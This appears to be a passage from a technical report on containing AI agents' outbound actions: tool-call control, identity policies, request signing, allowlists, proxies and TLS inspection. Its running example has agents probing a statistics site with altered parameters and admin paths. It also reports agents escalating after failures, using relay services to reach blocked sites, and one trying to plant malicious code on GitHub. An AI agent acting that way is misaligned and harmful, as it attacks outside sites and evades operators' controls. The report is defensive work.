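Some newer products, such as Airlock Digital's Agentic Control, check what the agent is about to do. In *Agentic AI Control & Governance* (2026), the company says application control governs which programs can run, while Agentic Control governs what they can do once they're running. Airlock announced the product in August 2026 and has since released it in version 7.1 of its software.

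According to Airlock Digital's *Agentic Control*, administrators write rules for which commands agents may use, and can set different rules for the employee on the same machine. When a supported agent such as Codex or Claude proposes an action, the product checks the action against the rules before it runs. If the rules forbid it, the product sends that decision back to the agent, and the administrator can add a reason or an approved alternative.

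Airlock argues for replying to the agent because a bare refusal may push it towards riskier methods. That fits the case from March in which an agent looking for Thai statistics escalated each time an attempt failed. According to Help Net Security, the company also claims that its replies get the agent "to the right outcome on the first retry". That seems optimistic, because in the statistics example the table is missing from the page, and an administrator may have no approved alternative to offer.

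Agentic Control runs on the endpoint, but it belongs with runtime controls because it governs the agent's tool calls. How much it could affect requests 2 and 3 depends on how the agent sends them.

If the agent uses a command that contains the full web address, the product can read the altered value or the administrative path before anything leaves the laptop. This meets the conditions of path, visibility and timing, but the administrator still needs a suitable rule. Airlock Digital says its rules can limit a remote-login program to one approved host. A similar rule for web requests would allow requests to the statistics office, including both probes. A stricter rule that permits only the part of the site with public tables would stop request 3, but probably not request 2.

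If the agent writes a Python script and runs it, the address need not appear in the command. A product that also reads the script before it runs might find the address there, unless the script computes its addresses while running, for example from a page it has just downloaded. The administrator could forbid Python altogether, but would lose the data analysis that many companies want from an agent.

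The agent might instead use a fetch function or a browser, in which case the endpoint product depends on what the agent's runtime exposes. According to Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide for developers, the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex offer hooks, which pass details of the next action to other software and let that software block it. A hook on a fetch function could provide the whole address, but a hook on a browser may provide only an instruction to click a button. If the fetch function runs on the vendor's servers, the laptop takes no action that the endpoint product could check.

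## Why identity-based access policies do not cover outside websites

An identity-based access policy applies wherever the agent runs. An agent in a vendor's data centre has to sign in before it can open the company's files, just as an agent on a managed laptop does, and the company can refuse either one. Many companies already have systems for this, and they work well for the company's own files and applications. The statistics office's public page is not one of the company's resources, and the agent does not sign in to open it, so the policy does not cover it.

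### How an access decision works

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual parts of a zero trust system. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a company checks each request for access to a resource, rather than trusting a person or machine merely for being on its network. The guide calls the person or program making the request the "subject".

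Suppose that before looking up the unemployment rate, the agent needs sales figures from a company database. The decision then takes four steps:

1. The agent authenticates, which means it proves its identity, for example with a key that the company issued to it.
2. A policy engine compares the request with the company's rules. It can take into account the agent's role, the state of the device, the database's own requirements and reports of current threats.
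3. If the answer is yes, a second component, the policy administrator, creates a token for the session. A token is a temporary credential that the agent presents to the database.
4. An enforcement point in front of the database checks that the policy administrator has approved the session and lets the agent in. It can also end the session later if the approval is withdrawn.

The policy engine may require a request to meet every criterion, or it may calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. It can also take into account the subject's recent behaviour. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A request for more than 100 might trigger an alert.

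Microsoft's Entra ID works the same way. According to Microsoft's documentation for agents, Conditional Access evaluates the company's policy whenever Entra issues or refreshes a token. Each token has one subject and one audience (the resource it is for), so an agent that needs two databases typically needs two tokens. The company must also register the resource in Entra, which it can do for its sales database but not for someone else's public page.

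### Which resources the policy covers

The limit is easier to see with a little notation. Let *S* be the set of subjects, *A* the set of actions, such as reading and writing, and *R* the set of resources whose enforcement points honour the company's policy. At any given moment, the policy is a function

*d* : *S* × *A* × *R* → {allow, refuse}

So *d* gives an answer for every combination of a subject, an action and a resource in *R*. A change in the agent's role, device or risk score can change that answer, but not which resources are in *R*.

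The sales database is in *R*, but the statistics office's page, *w*, is not, so *d*(agent, read, *w*) is undefined. An undefined decision is different from a refusal, which requires an enforcement point that consults the company's policy engine and acts on the answer. The statistics office's server has no connection to that engine and sends the page to anyone who requests it.

Suppose an administrator notices request 2, which has the altered value, and revokes all the agent's permissions. The function *d* now returns "refuse" for every action on every resource in *R*, so the agent can no longer open the sales database or read an email. It can still send request 3 for the administrative page, because an anonymous request never needed the company's permission. The policy fails the path condition because its enforcement points are in front of the company's resources, and the request goes to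 an outside website.

Microsoft describes a stricter default policy that blocks any agent the company has not approved from accessing chosen resources. This protects the company from unreviewed agents, but an unapproved agent can still contact the statistics office.

Rose and colleagues write that "the tenets of ZTA do not directly apply" (ZTA is zero trust architecture) to a public page, because the site owner cannot control visitors' devices and the page requires no login. Some companies give every device on the network a basic connection and use identity only to restrict company resources. They warn that a malicious user could still explore such a network or use it to flood a third party's systems with traffic, and conclude that the company still has to monitor for such behaviour and respond to it.

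In one example, the gap is deliberate. Visitors to a company's conference centre can use the internet but cannot open the company's systems, and may not even be able to find them. This is sensible for protecting the company, but an agent with no permissions is in much the same position as these visitors and could still reach outside websites.

Zero trust involves more than identity. Rose and colleagues say a full solution also divides the network and places gateways between its parts, and they expect the company to observe all its network traffic. They also suggest using reports of new attacks to block connections from company machines to dangerous destinations. These measures can affect outgoing traffic, but a gateway that does so is an egress control, like the web filter in an endpoint suite.

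The set *R* also does not exactly match the company's property, because an outside website can join *R* if its owner agrees to rely on the company's identity service. For example, a subscription data provider might let its customers' staff sign in with their work accounts, and a customer could then withdraw an agent's access to the paid pages. But the provider's login page has to remain open to people who have not signed in, so an agent could still probe it without an account.

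Conversely, some of the company's own resources may be outside *R*. An agent that opens a resource with an API key (a fixed secret that a program sends with its request) bypasses Entra's process for issuing tokens. Microsoft warns that Conditional Access policies do not apply in that case.

### The criticism that identity leaves out context

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago criticised identity-based control more broadly. They argue that traditional systems authenticate a subject, give it a fixed set of permissions, and then authorise anything those permissions allow. Such a system has little information about the purpose of a request, the sensitivity of the data, what the agent did earlier, or who will receive the information next.

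The criticism applies to probing even where the policy covers the website. If the company owned the statistics site and the agent had permission to read from it, the agent would present the same valid token with requests 1 and 2, and both would count as reading. The access policy would allow both unless someone had also written a rule about the parameter's value.

Tran and colleagues' description fits older systems better than it fits zero trust. The policy engine that Rose and colleagues describe can take account of history, as in the example of the personnel officer. However, a sudden jump in the number of records is much easier to measure than a change of purpose. Request 2 goes to a site that the agent has just used, at a normal time of day and with normal volume.

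Missing context and missing coverage are separate problems. A policy engine with complete information about the agent's purpose would make better decisions about the resources in *R*, but no system would consult it about *w*. Tran and colleagues' design addresses both problems by putting the context checks in a gateway through which all of the agent's outside actions must pass.

### Microsoft's newer controls for agents

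Microsoft, which has been redesigning its identity products for agents, offers the best reply to these objections. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced new features for containing the risk from agents and continuously adjusting their protection. Help Net Security describes three that are relevant to probing.

Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only for as long as the task requires. The agent starts with no standing permissions and can never have more permissions than its user, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*. The feature was in preview by 17 November, when *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described it. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*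 (Nair, 2026) says the preview helps administrators find agents with excessive permissions in connected business applications.

This answers a good part of Tran and colleagues' criticism, because the permissions now depend on the task instead of being fixed. But an agent needs no permissions to look up a published unemployment rate, since the page is public. An agent with exactly the right permissions for this task therefore has none, and it can still send all three requests.

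The other two features are more promising here. Dynamic Agent Risk combines signals from the agent's identity, device, network and runtime to estimate whether its actions are drifting from what its user or the company intended. When that estimate changes, Dynamic Conditional Access can block writing while allowing reading, require a person's approval, restrict the agent's network connections, or stop the agent.

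Restricting the network or stopping the agent could prevent request 3, but a sensor would first have to read request 2 and report it as suspicious, and the risk estimate would have to rise before the agent sent request 3. A component in the agent's runtime or on its route to the internet would then have to carry out the restriction. The identity service can identify the agent to that component, but it cannot block the connection by itself.

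Even if everything worked, the statistics office would already have received request 2, but stopping the agent then could still prevent further attempts on the site.

In an example from Microsoft, reported by Help Net Security, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system then removes its permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them. Identity controls suit this case because the agent is using a company resource, and approving expenses requires a permission that the company can take away.

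Conditional Access also does not fully cover the company's own resources, because the policy that applies depends on how the agent gets access. The table summarises Microsoft's documentation and adds the case of a public page.

| How the agent gets access | Subject of the Entra token | Policies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of an employee | The employee | Policies for users and groups |
| As itself | The agent's own identity | Policies for agent identities |
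| Through a user account made for the agent | That user account | Policies for that account, but not those for "all users" |
| With an API key | No token | None |
| By opening a public web page | No token | None |

An access policy written for agent identities does not cover agents that work through an employee's sign-in, which Microsoft says is the most common pattern.

### What identity does achieve

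Identity controls limit what an agent can do with the company's credentials. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly assigned roles may read or change sensitive data beyond what its operator intended. Narrow permissions can also protect outsiders. For example, if a company maintains a client's servers and keeps the client's passwords in its password store, blocking an agent's access to that store prevents it from taking the passwords and using them to break into the servers.

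A separate identity for each agent also helps a company distinguish what an employee did from what an agent did on the employee's behalf. Microsoft is extending such identities to agents that its security sensors discover, including unregistered ones. If the statistics office complains about request 2, the company can't use the identity service alone to find out which agent sent it, because the agent never requested a token from that service. The company needs a network or runtime record that links the connection to the agent.

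Identity can also determine which network rule applies to an agent. In identity-aware web filtering, a filter on the outgoing route finds out which agent is making a connection and applies that agent's rule. A research agent might be allowed to visit official statistics sites, for example, while the agent that processes expenses might have no access to outside websites. If *W* is the set of all web hosts, the filter applies a function

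*e* : *S* × *W* → {allow, refuse}

Unlike *d*, this function is defined for the statistics office. The company can refuse the connection without the office's cooperation because the enforcement point is on the agent's side.

A company may have to buy the two functions separately, because Microsoft's network controls for agents require another product, Entra Internet Access, according to its documentation. A company that has only set up Conditional Access for its files and applications has *d* but not *e*. Alongside Conditional Access, Microsoft's overview of agent identities lists network controls, including a filter that uses threat intelligence to keep agents away from malicious resources. As with SmartScreen, there would be no reason for this filter to block the statistics office.

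The filter also has to identify the agent correctly. An ordinary encrypted connection does not identify the agent, so software on the machine or a login at the proxy has to. If the agent runs a script under an employee's account, the filter may apply the employee's rule, which probably allows more sites. If the agent's own rule allows the statistics office, *e* allows all three requests, as does any rule based only on the host.

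### Letting the website check who is asking

Another approach is to let the website decide. Web clients usually identify themselves with a line of text called the user-agent header, which anyone can copy. To admit one company's agents and refuse another's, a site therefore needs better evidence of who sent a request.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for automated clients to provide that evidence by signing their requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, and works as follows:

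1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain.
2. For each request, the operator's software puts together a short text *m*. This contains chosen parts of the request, such as the host name, along with the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature of *m*, then adds the signature and a list of the signed parts to the request's headers.
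4. The website, or a company that screens its traffic, obtains the public key, rebuilds *m* from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text. An impostor can copy the operator's name but cannot produce a new valid signature. The expiry time limits how long a copied signature works.

However, a valid signature doesn't show whether the request is a probe. If the agent's software signs request 2, the check succeeds as it does for request 1. The signature's value as evidence depends on which parts of the request the software signs. If *m* includes the host name but not the path or parameters, someone could change the altered value again in transit without invalidating the signature. If *m* includes the full address, the signature ties the operator to the exact request, which is better evidence for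 a complaint but still doesn't stop the probe.

Knowing the origin still helps a site's owner, who can limit how many requests one operator's agents may send, refuse them entirely, or contact the right organisation. In the UN case, valid signatures would have been much stronger evidence of OpenAI's involvement than the traffic labels were.

Adoption began with a few large companies. OpenAI started signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. Amazon announced signing for its hosted agent browser later that year. Also in 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, took up Web Bot Auth. Support from a few large companies can spread a scheme quickly because one screening company can check signatures for many sites that would never write the software themselves.

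Signing is voluntary, though, and people's browsers do not normally sign their requests. A public statistics site therefore has to admit unsigned visitors, so an agent can enter anonymously by leaving out its signature. The site's owner could require signatures from all traffic that appears automated, but would then need a reliable way to recognise automation, which signing was supposed to make easier.

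An honest operator's agent may also send unsigned requests by accident. For example, the operator's browser might sign every request, while a script the agent runs from the command line signs none. A forward proxy could sign requests from both if all traffic goes through it and it can decrypt the requests to add the headers. Keeping the private key in the proxy also prevents a hijacked agent from copying it. But if the agent goes through an outside service such as urlquery.net, the website receives that service's signature or none.

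A hacker can register a domain, publish a key and sign every probe correctly. The site therefore needs a list of operators it trusts, or a record of how each operator's agents have behaved. Signatures make such a record possible by linking an operator's requests over time, but they are little help with an operator the site has never dealt with.

### Credentials that the operator never issued

Even when a website asks for credentials, the agent operator's policy does not cover it. The site's owner decides which credentials it accepts, and these may include some the operator has never heard of, such as the exposed key in the Victorian Department of Health case. Revoking all of an agent's permissions would not have cancelled that key, because only the department, or whoever ran the system for it, could do so.

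A site's owner can make a key that an agent finds less useful by tying it to a particular client, so that the server also requires a signature made with that client's private key. An agent that found the first key in public could not produce the signature. This also protects against the use of stolen keys in general, but every site that issues keys has to set it up, and it cannot protect a key that a site deliberately gives to all its visitors, as the New South Wales crime map did.

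## Limiting which websites an agent can reach

A company can decide whether its agents may connect to the statistics office's server, even though it can't make that server follow the company's access policy. The usual tool is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations an agent may connect to. How well this works depends first on where the company enforces the list.

### Why the control must be outside the agent

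If the operator writes the website list into the agent's instructions, the limit holds only while the model follows them, and planted text or a difficult task may lead it not to. Building the list into the fetch function is more reliable, but a script started from the command line bypasses that function. A firewall on the agent's own machine covers both routes, unless the agent has administrator rights there and can change the firewall's settings.

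The operator needs what NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls a reference monitor, which checks every request, resists tampering, and is reliable enough to trust. Instructions to the model meet none of these conditions, but a filter on a separate machine can meet all three, provided the agent can't administer that machine and has no other route to the internet.

Tran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of computer networks. SANE, a 2006 design, replaced a company's patchwork of firewalls and access lists with one central server that decided who could connect to what, while the network's switches only carried out its decisions. Ethane developed the idea a year later. In a system like this for agents, an operator writes the rule "research agents may reach the statistics office" in one place, and the network enforces it regardless of what the agent concludes.

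The network is a better place than the agent itself to limit which websites the agent can reach, because a manipulated agent can't reliably restrain itself. A well-known objection is the end-to-end argument, set out by Saltzer, Reed and Clark in 1984 and often summarised as "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues reply that the actual argument is narrower, and places a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely.

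That is convincing for decisions about destinations. But Tran and colleagues' further claim that central control "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere" is too strong for probing. The website is also an endpoint of the connection, and only the statistics office knows which paths and parameters are valid on its server. By the same test, then, only the office can reject every improper request. The operator's network, unlike the office, can stop a request before it arrives.

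### Refusing connections by default

The internet normally lets any machine send traffic to any other. *Off by Default!*, a 2005 paper, proposed reversing this so that no machine could contact another without explicit permission. Related designs from the same period required a sender to get the receiver's permission first. Tran and colleagues adapt the idea by giving an agent, for each task, a narrow, revocable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

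In the version for agents, the operator's own policy authority decides whether the agent may send traffic to the statistics office. The office has no say, though it would have made that decision in the designs that asked the receiver. A permission that expires with the task still has an advantage over a permanent list, because an agent that needs the office for ten minutes can't probe it afterward.

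Refusal by default is also standard security advice. Under control SC-7(5) in SP 800-53, organisations deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The rule covers both incoming and outgoing traffic and should leave only "essential and approved" connections, according to myctrl.tools' *Boundary Protection*. The older wording, in csf.tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, applied the rule at managed interfaces, the controlled points where a system meets other networks. The current version also lets an organisation apply it to systems of its choice, so a company could use it on the machines that run agents without cutting off its staff's network access.

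The condition about routes comes from the parent control, SC-7. *System and Communications Protection*, from FedRAMP (the US government's programme for assessing cloud services), says that under SC-7 a system may connect to external networks only through managed interfaces.

Companies often apply the rule in only one direction. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. In February 2026 the company added a firewall that blocked all incoming connections except remote login, but the agents could still contact any website.

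### Four ways to recognise a destination

Allowlists identify websites by name, but networks deliver traffic to numeric addresses. Hundreds of sites may share one address, and a site's address may change often. The table compares four ways of applying an allowlist without decrypting the traffic.

| Method | What it checks | Several sites at one address | Changing addresses | Encrypted server names |
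|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The numeric address and port | Allows all of them | Rules go out of date | No effect |
| DNS name | The name the agent looks up | May allow all of them | Can follow the changes | No direct effect |
| Server name in the handshake | The name in the client's opening message | Tells them apart if the client names the site honestly | No effect | Hide the name it needs |
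| Forward proxy | The host the client asks the proxy to contact | Tells them apart, with one gap | No effect | No effect |

Suppose the statistics office uses a content delivery network, a company that serves many customers' sites from shared machines. If the operator allows the office's IP address, the agent could also probe other sites at that address, such as a museum's. If the network then moves the office's site to a new address, the agent loses access to the statistics but can still reach the sites that remain at the old one. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) calls IP-based rules insufficient for outside services. Maiti reports the same difficulty, so a company must either update its rules regularly or use a tool that follows domain names.

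In the simpler of two kinds of filtering by DNS name, the resolver (the service that turns names into addresses) does not return addresses for blocked names. Maiti's company added DNS filtering in March 2026. It is cheap and easy to install, but it blocks only the lookup, not the connection, so it doesn't stop a program that already has the address or gets it from another resolver.

The stronger version connects the resolver to a firewall that starts by blocking every address. When the resolver answers a lookup for a listed name, the firewall allows connections to the addresses in that answer. If an agent looks up an unlisted name elsewhere, the firewall still blocks the address unless a listed site shares it. The museum remains exposed because it shares an address with a listed site.

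A filter that reads the server name in the TLS handshake can distinguish between websites at the same hosting provider. However, the client writes that name and can request a different site once encryption begins. Encrypted Client Hello causes a larger problem because the part of the message that remains readable typically identifies only the hosting provider. The operator must then either block the connection or allow every site behind that provider. The operator can often avoid this choice by turning off Encrypted Client Hello in the agent's software, because sites that support it generally accept ordinary handshakes too.

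A forward proxy handles these problems best. The client names the host in its CONNECT request, so filtering by name still works when the later handshake encrypts the name. The proxy also looks up the host's address itself. However, a server that hosts several sites may answer a request for one site through a tunnel opened for another, and the proxy can't detect this without decrypting the traffic. Some programs also don't work through a proxy, so the operator has to replace them or do without them.

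For most operators, the sensible arrangement is probably a firewall that blocks everything except the route to a proxy, with the list of names in the proxy. The choice also depends on the cloud provider. Podala Narasimha compares the three largest providers' services for running Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across many machines in small units called pods:

- **Amazon:** the standard network rules can't match host names, so the operator has to add Cilium (separate networking software that can) or force traffic through a proxy.
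- **Microsoft:** name filtering is a paid extra, and Microsoft warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod.
- **Google:** name rules are available, but each name can cover at most 50 addresses.

Few research agents would come near Microsoft's figure. Google's limit could matter for a permitted site on a large delivery network, which the agent might reach on some attempts but not others. This unreliability is worse than a nuisance if the agent responds to failure by trying something more aggressive.

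### A policy with three exits

Podala Narasimha gives a sample policy for agents that help run a company's computer systems. It assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent, and works as follows:

1. The policy blocks all traffic into and out of the agent's pod.
2. It opens a route to the cluster's own DNS service, so that the agent can look up names.
3. It opens a route to a gateway, which checks each tool call before passing it to the servers that perform it.
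4. It opens a route to one outside host name, on port 443, where the agent's language model runs.

The agent has no route even to the Kubernetes control interface. The network policy is a Kubernetes setting, so an agent that could reach that interface with the right credentials might rewrite its own restrictions.

Under this policy, an agent trying to look up the unemployment rate can get the statistics office's numeric address, because the sample permits lookups of any name. A lookup doesn't open a connection to the site, though, and the firewall refuses the connection for all three requests, so the office receives nothing and the user gets no figure.

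If the operator wants the figure, it can put a lookup tool behind the gateway. The agent sends its question to the tool, and the tool's server contacts the office. The server needs its own permission to contact the office, and it is now the component that could send a probe. The agent's policy is as strict as before, but the operator also has to restrict the server. Podala Narasimha's design applies the same default refusal to it.

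Podala Narasimha gives instructions for building a policy but reports no measurements of how often the design stops an attack. The case for the design rests on how networks operate, which is reasonably strong evidence for a question as simple as whether a connection can open. Operators can test this in a few minutes by trying to connect to an unlisted site they own.

### Different lists for different jobs

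A single list for a whole company tends to grow until it contains every site that any agent has ever needed. Maiti's design avoids this by giving each type of agent its own list:

- **Research and development agents** may reach Anthropic's model service, the code-hosting platform GitHub and the project-management service Linear.
- **Operations agents** may reach Anthropic's model service and the messaging services Slack and Telegram.
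- **Security audit agents** may reach the company's own agent machines, an internal Google Cloud address and Anthropic's model service.

The network blocks and logs any attempt to reach another destination. None of these agents could contact the statistics office, and none has an obvious need to. A separate research agent could have its own list of allowed official statistics sites, which the other agents still couldn't reach.

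Even these short lists leave an agent able to misuse the sites they approve. The most serious conduct in AISI's test was on GitHub, where an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project. An agent with Maiti's development list could try the same thing, because the list approves the address of GitHub's API but doesn't restrict what the agent does there. A company could also narrow the agent's GitHub permissions, but that is an identity control.

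Maiti's paper also gives little evidence of how well the allowlists work. It reports results from a 90-day deployment, but in March 2026 the agents' machines still used DNS filtering, and the company was still moving to a system that included per-agent allowlists. The audit found and fixed four serious problems, but these were all exposed or poorly protected credentials, and finding them did not involve testing outgoing connections.

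### Fewer possible targets

Like a firewall on the laptop, an allowlist blocks all three requests to the statistics office unless the office is on the list, in which case it allows all three. The list reduces the number of sites an agent can probe, but doesn't distinguish a probe from an ordinary visit.

In the published cases, some of the affected sites had little to do with the agent's task. Agents left messages on a teacher's chemistry wiki, and others filled a Vanderbilt University log with queries for crime data that the university didn't hold. Nobody would have put either site on an allowlist for research into public statistics, so the list would have protected both from direct requests.

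By contrast, an operator would probably have approved Services Australia, the AIHW and Data USA because they were natural places to look for data. The allowlist would then have let the probes through. Allowlists therefore protect unrelated sites better than they protect the public data providers that agents have repeatedly targeted.

Allowlists help providers indirectly by keeping the number of exposed sites small. An operator with 40 approved sites can contact their owners, agree on a request limit, or use a documented data interface instead of the public pages, which it couldn't do for the whole web.

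### Listed services that contact other sites

An allowlist controls which hosts the agent contacts directly, but some hosts will open pages on other hosts on request. The agents that Cable and colleagues studied used urlquery.net in this way. If an operator lists such a service, perhaps because its security staff use it, the agent can use the service to open the statistics office's page, even if the office's website is not on the list.

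Let *L* be the set of listed hosts, and let *F*(*h*) be the set of hosts that *h* will contact when a client asks it to. After one such step, the agent can reach

*L* ∪ ⋃ *F*(*h*), taken over every *h* in *L*

For an ordinary website, *F*(*h*) is empty. For a service that opens any address it receives, *F*(*h*) is close to the entire public web, so one such entry can let the agent reach sites the list was meant to block. The services in *F*(*h*) may also contact further hosts. Many relays can send only simple page requests, which rules out some attacks but not requests 2 and 3, since those are simple page requests.

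A redirect from a listed site to an unlisted one doesn't bypass the filter, because the agent has to open a new connection to follow it, and the filter checks that connection like any other.

Before adding a host to the allowlist, an operator therefore has to check which other sites the host can contact, as well as what it contains. Page scanners, converters and archives are fairly easy to identify because they exist to open other people's pages. Large platforms are harder to identify because one that mainly stores files or messages may also fetch links or run its users' code. Sometimes the operator can turn off that feature or allow a narrower address. Otherwise, the operator has to assume that allowing the platform gives the agent access to whatever the platform can reach.

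Under Podala Narasimha's policy, sensitive data can still leave through the model endpoint, as the paper acknowledges, because the agent has to send its context to the model provider. Some providers also offer web search or page fetching on their own servers. If the operator leaves such a feature on, the agent may be able to read outside websites without a direct route to them, so the operator has to restrict the feature in the provider's settings.

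A company's own tools can accidentally relay an agent's requests. In server-side request forgery, a flawed server makes requests to addresses that an outsider chooses. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists this among the familiar software bugs that agents' tools can expose when the tools don't check their inputs properly. A lookup tool behind the gateway should accept a region and a year, and build the web address itself. If it accepts any address the agent supplies, only the tool's own network policy limits where the request can go.

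An allowlist cannot monitor or control what an outside service does once data leaves the company, a limit that Tran and colleagues concede their gateway also has.

### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools. After the incident, AISI said it was adding fine-grained network controls, which all its other evaluations already had, to its simulated networks for cyber tests. Internet access will also no longer be the default, and staff will have to justify it.

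Allowing only the download sites might not have prevented the agent's worst behavior. Many security tools are on GitHub, where the agent caused the most trouble, so an obvious list of allowed sites would have included GitHub. The list would still have blocked the anonymity network that the agent used for some of its traffic. With a local copy of the tools, AISI could have closed the outside connection completely, but the test would have been less realistic. A human attacker can search for a new tool halfway through an attack, and AISI wants to measure what a model could do in the same position.

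Anthropic took a stricter approach. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and says it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding runs that may have reached the internet. It later resumed them under new rules. By default, each evaluation now runs in a sandbox that has no internet access and connects only to the model's own interface. Testers must check this before every evaluation. Anthropic says it follows these rules internally and has asked outside organisations to commit to them if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

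This is a default, not a complete ban, because Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet. Where outside organisations run such evaluations on unreleased models, Anthropic intends to work out with them whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its scope.

Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security programme that began in April. Most of the programme's work came before Anthropic discovered the incidents. The block could not have prevented them, because they took place in a partner's test environment and the traffic didn't pass through Anthropic's clusters. A company that uses a vendor's hosted agent is in the same position, so it needs the vendor to apply the list, and it needs a way to check that the vendor has done so.

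The requirement to check before each evaluation may be the most useful of these changes for other operators. The models in the July disclosures did not have to defeat a network control, because someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. An operator should test the connection from every tool the agent has, since testing the fetch function doesn't show what the command line can reach.

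### Agents that need the open web

An allowlist suits an agent that uses the same few services every day, but it works much less well for a research agent, whose job is often to find sources that nobody listed in advance. If a user asks about unemployment in a small region, the best figures may be on a municipal site that the operator has never heard of.

Even narrow jobs require exceptions, which Maiti found difficult to manage when agents needed temporary access to new destinations during development. Tran and colleagues note that fixed rules work best when the operator knows the agents and their tasks beforehand, but real agents may start other agents and pick up new tools as they work.

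For a task that needs the internet, Podala Narasimha proposes sending the traffic through a proxy that inspects it and asking a person to approve the access. Access is still refused by default, but the person now has to make the difficult decision. They can judge whether an unfamiliar municipal site fits the task, but they can't predict whether the agent will behave properly once it gets there. After approving twenty harmless sites in an afternoon, they may also stop reading the requests, a problem that Podala Narasimha acknowledges with approvals in general.

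Operators can also reduce the number of live connections by having a research agent search a stored collection of pages first and ask for live access only when the collection lacks the answer. The agent can't probe the original site through a stored copy, but the copy may be out of date, and charts that load their data on request often don't work in it. Operators could also give one agent open web access but no company data or credentials, and have it pass its findings to another agent that has no web access. This protects the company well, but the first agent can still probe outside websites.

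Operators whose agents must be able to visit any website need rules about what an agent may send, such as limits on HTTP methods, URL paths and form contents. They can also tie network access to a particular program, so that a browser can reach the web but a script can't.

There is little research to help them choose. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the systems in which agents run. Only one was mainly about network egress control. That paper tested a pair of firewalls for messages between agents and found that they greatly reduced successful attacks on privacy and security in simulations. It did not test whether an allowlist reduces probing of outside websites.

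The count probably understates the amount of relevant research. Rashidi's initial search terms included "sandbox", "capability" and "access control", but none for firewalls, proxies or outgoing traffic. The survey also put each paper in only one category. For example, it classed a system that restricts browser agents' web requests as an isolation architecture. Decades of work on ordinary firewalls also apply to agents, because a firewall blocks a connection the same way regardless of which program opens it.

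The more serious gap concerns how agents behave. Rashidi found one paper that measured how often agents take actions outside the scope of a harmless task, but no access-control paper that addressed the problem. No paper in the survey measured what an agent does after a network control refuses a connection. The agent might report that the site is unavailable, or look for a service on the allowlist that can fetch the page. The value of the allowlist depends a good deal on which response is more common.

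## Limiting what an agent may send when any website is allowed

An operator who lets a research agent visit any website can still restrict the requests it sends. For example, a rule might allow page fetches but refuse form submissions, or refuse any URL that resembles a known attack. A network filter can apply such rules to an encrypted connection only if the operator first decrypts the traffic.

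### How TLS inspection works

In TLS inspection, the operator puts a proxy on the agent's only route to the internet, and the proxy keeps one encrypted connection with the agent and another with the website. For request 2, which contains the altered value, the process is as follows:

1. Beforehand, the operator creates its own certificate authority, an issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It sets the agent's machine to trust this authority.
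2. When the agent's program tries to connect to the statistics office, the proxy answers instead. It presents a certificate in the office's name, signed by the operator's authority.
3. The program accepts the certificate because the machine trusts the authority, and it sets up encryption with the proxy.
4. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the office and checks the office's real certificate.
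5. The program sends request 2. The proxy decrypts it and can now apply rules to the method, path, parameters, login token and content.
6. If the rules allow the request, the proxy encrypts it again and forwards it. Otherwise it returns a refusal, and the office never receives the request.

The proxy now meets the conditions of path, visibility and timing, but inspection also creates risks. The agent's program can no longer check the website's certificate itself, so it depends on the proxy to do step 4 properly. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that a product that fails to do so and doesn't pass on error messages may weaken the protection further. The operator must also guard the authority's private key, because a thief could use it to impersonate any website to machines that trust the authority. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*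 (2019) encouraged administrators to review the US National Security Agency's advice on managing such risks.

The privacy risk depends on whose traffic the proxy decrypts. An agent that reads public pages from its own virtual machine exposes little private information. If the agent works in an employee's browser, the proxy may also be able to read the employee's private email and bank details. Operators often exempt banking and health sites from inspection, but then they can't apply rules about paths or content on those sites. It is simpler to give the agent its own machine and decrypt only that machine's traffic.

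Inspection also breaks some software. Many programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject the proxy's certificate until the operator's authority is added, which the operator can do in the template for the agent's machines. Other programs accept only a particular certificate or key, so they won't work through the proxy. Sites that require a certificate from the client will also refuse the connection, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key. In these last two cases, the operator usually has to exempt the connections from inspection or do without them.

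If the agent's only tool is a fetch function, the operator can check requests inside that function, which takes less work than decrypting them at the proxy. The operator still needs the proxy for an agent with a command line.

### Allowing only GET requests

Once the operator can read requests, the easiest rule to write allows GET and refuses POST. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* describes NemoClaw, a product whose outgoing rules can already specify the host, port, program, HTTP method and path. NemoClaw refuses any destination that isn't listed, so it is not designed for open browsing. An operator can't write path rules for a site it has never heard of, but it can use the same method rule for every site.

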